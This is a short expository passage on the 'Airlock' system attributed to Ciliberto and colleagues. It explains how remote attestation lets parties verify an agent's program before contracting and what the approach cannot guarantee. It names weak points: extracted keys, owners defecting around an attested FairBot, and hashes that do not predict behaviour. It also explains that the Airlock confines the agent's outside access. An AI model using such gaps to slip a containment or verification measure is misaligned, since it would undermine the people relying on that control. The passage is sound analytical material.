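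In the system of Ciliberto and colleagues, both parties use remote attestation to check the Airlock before they sign a contract. They don't need to trust the computer's owner, but they must trust its manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key.

Attestation can confirm which program is running, for example by a hash of a neural network's parameters, but people still need tests or proofs to predict what the program will do. The program's owner may also be able to ignore its output. For example, an attested FairBot could return C while its owner defects in some other way. The Airlock prevents this for the things it controls, because it holds the fee and the passport itself and is the agent's only route to the outside world.
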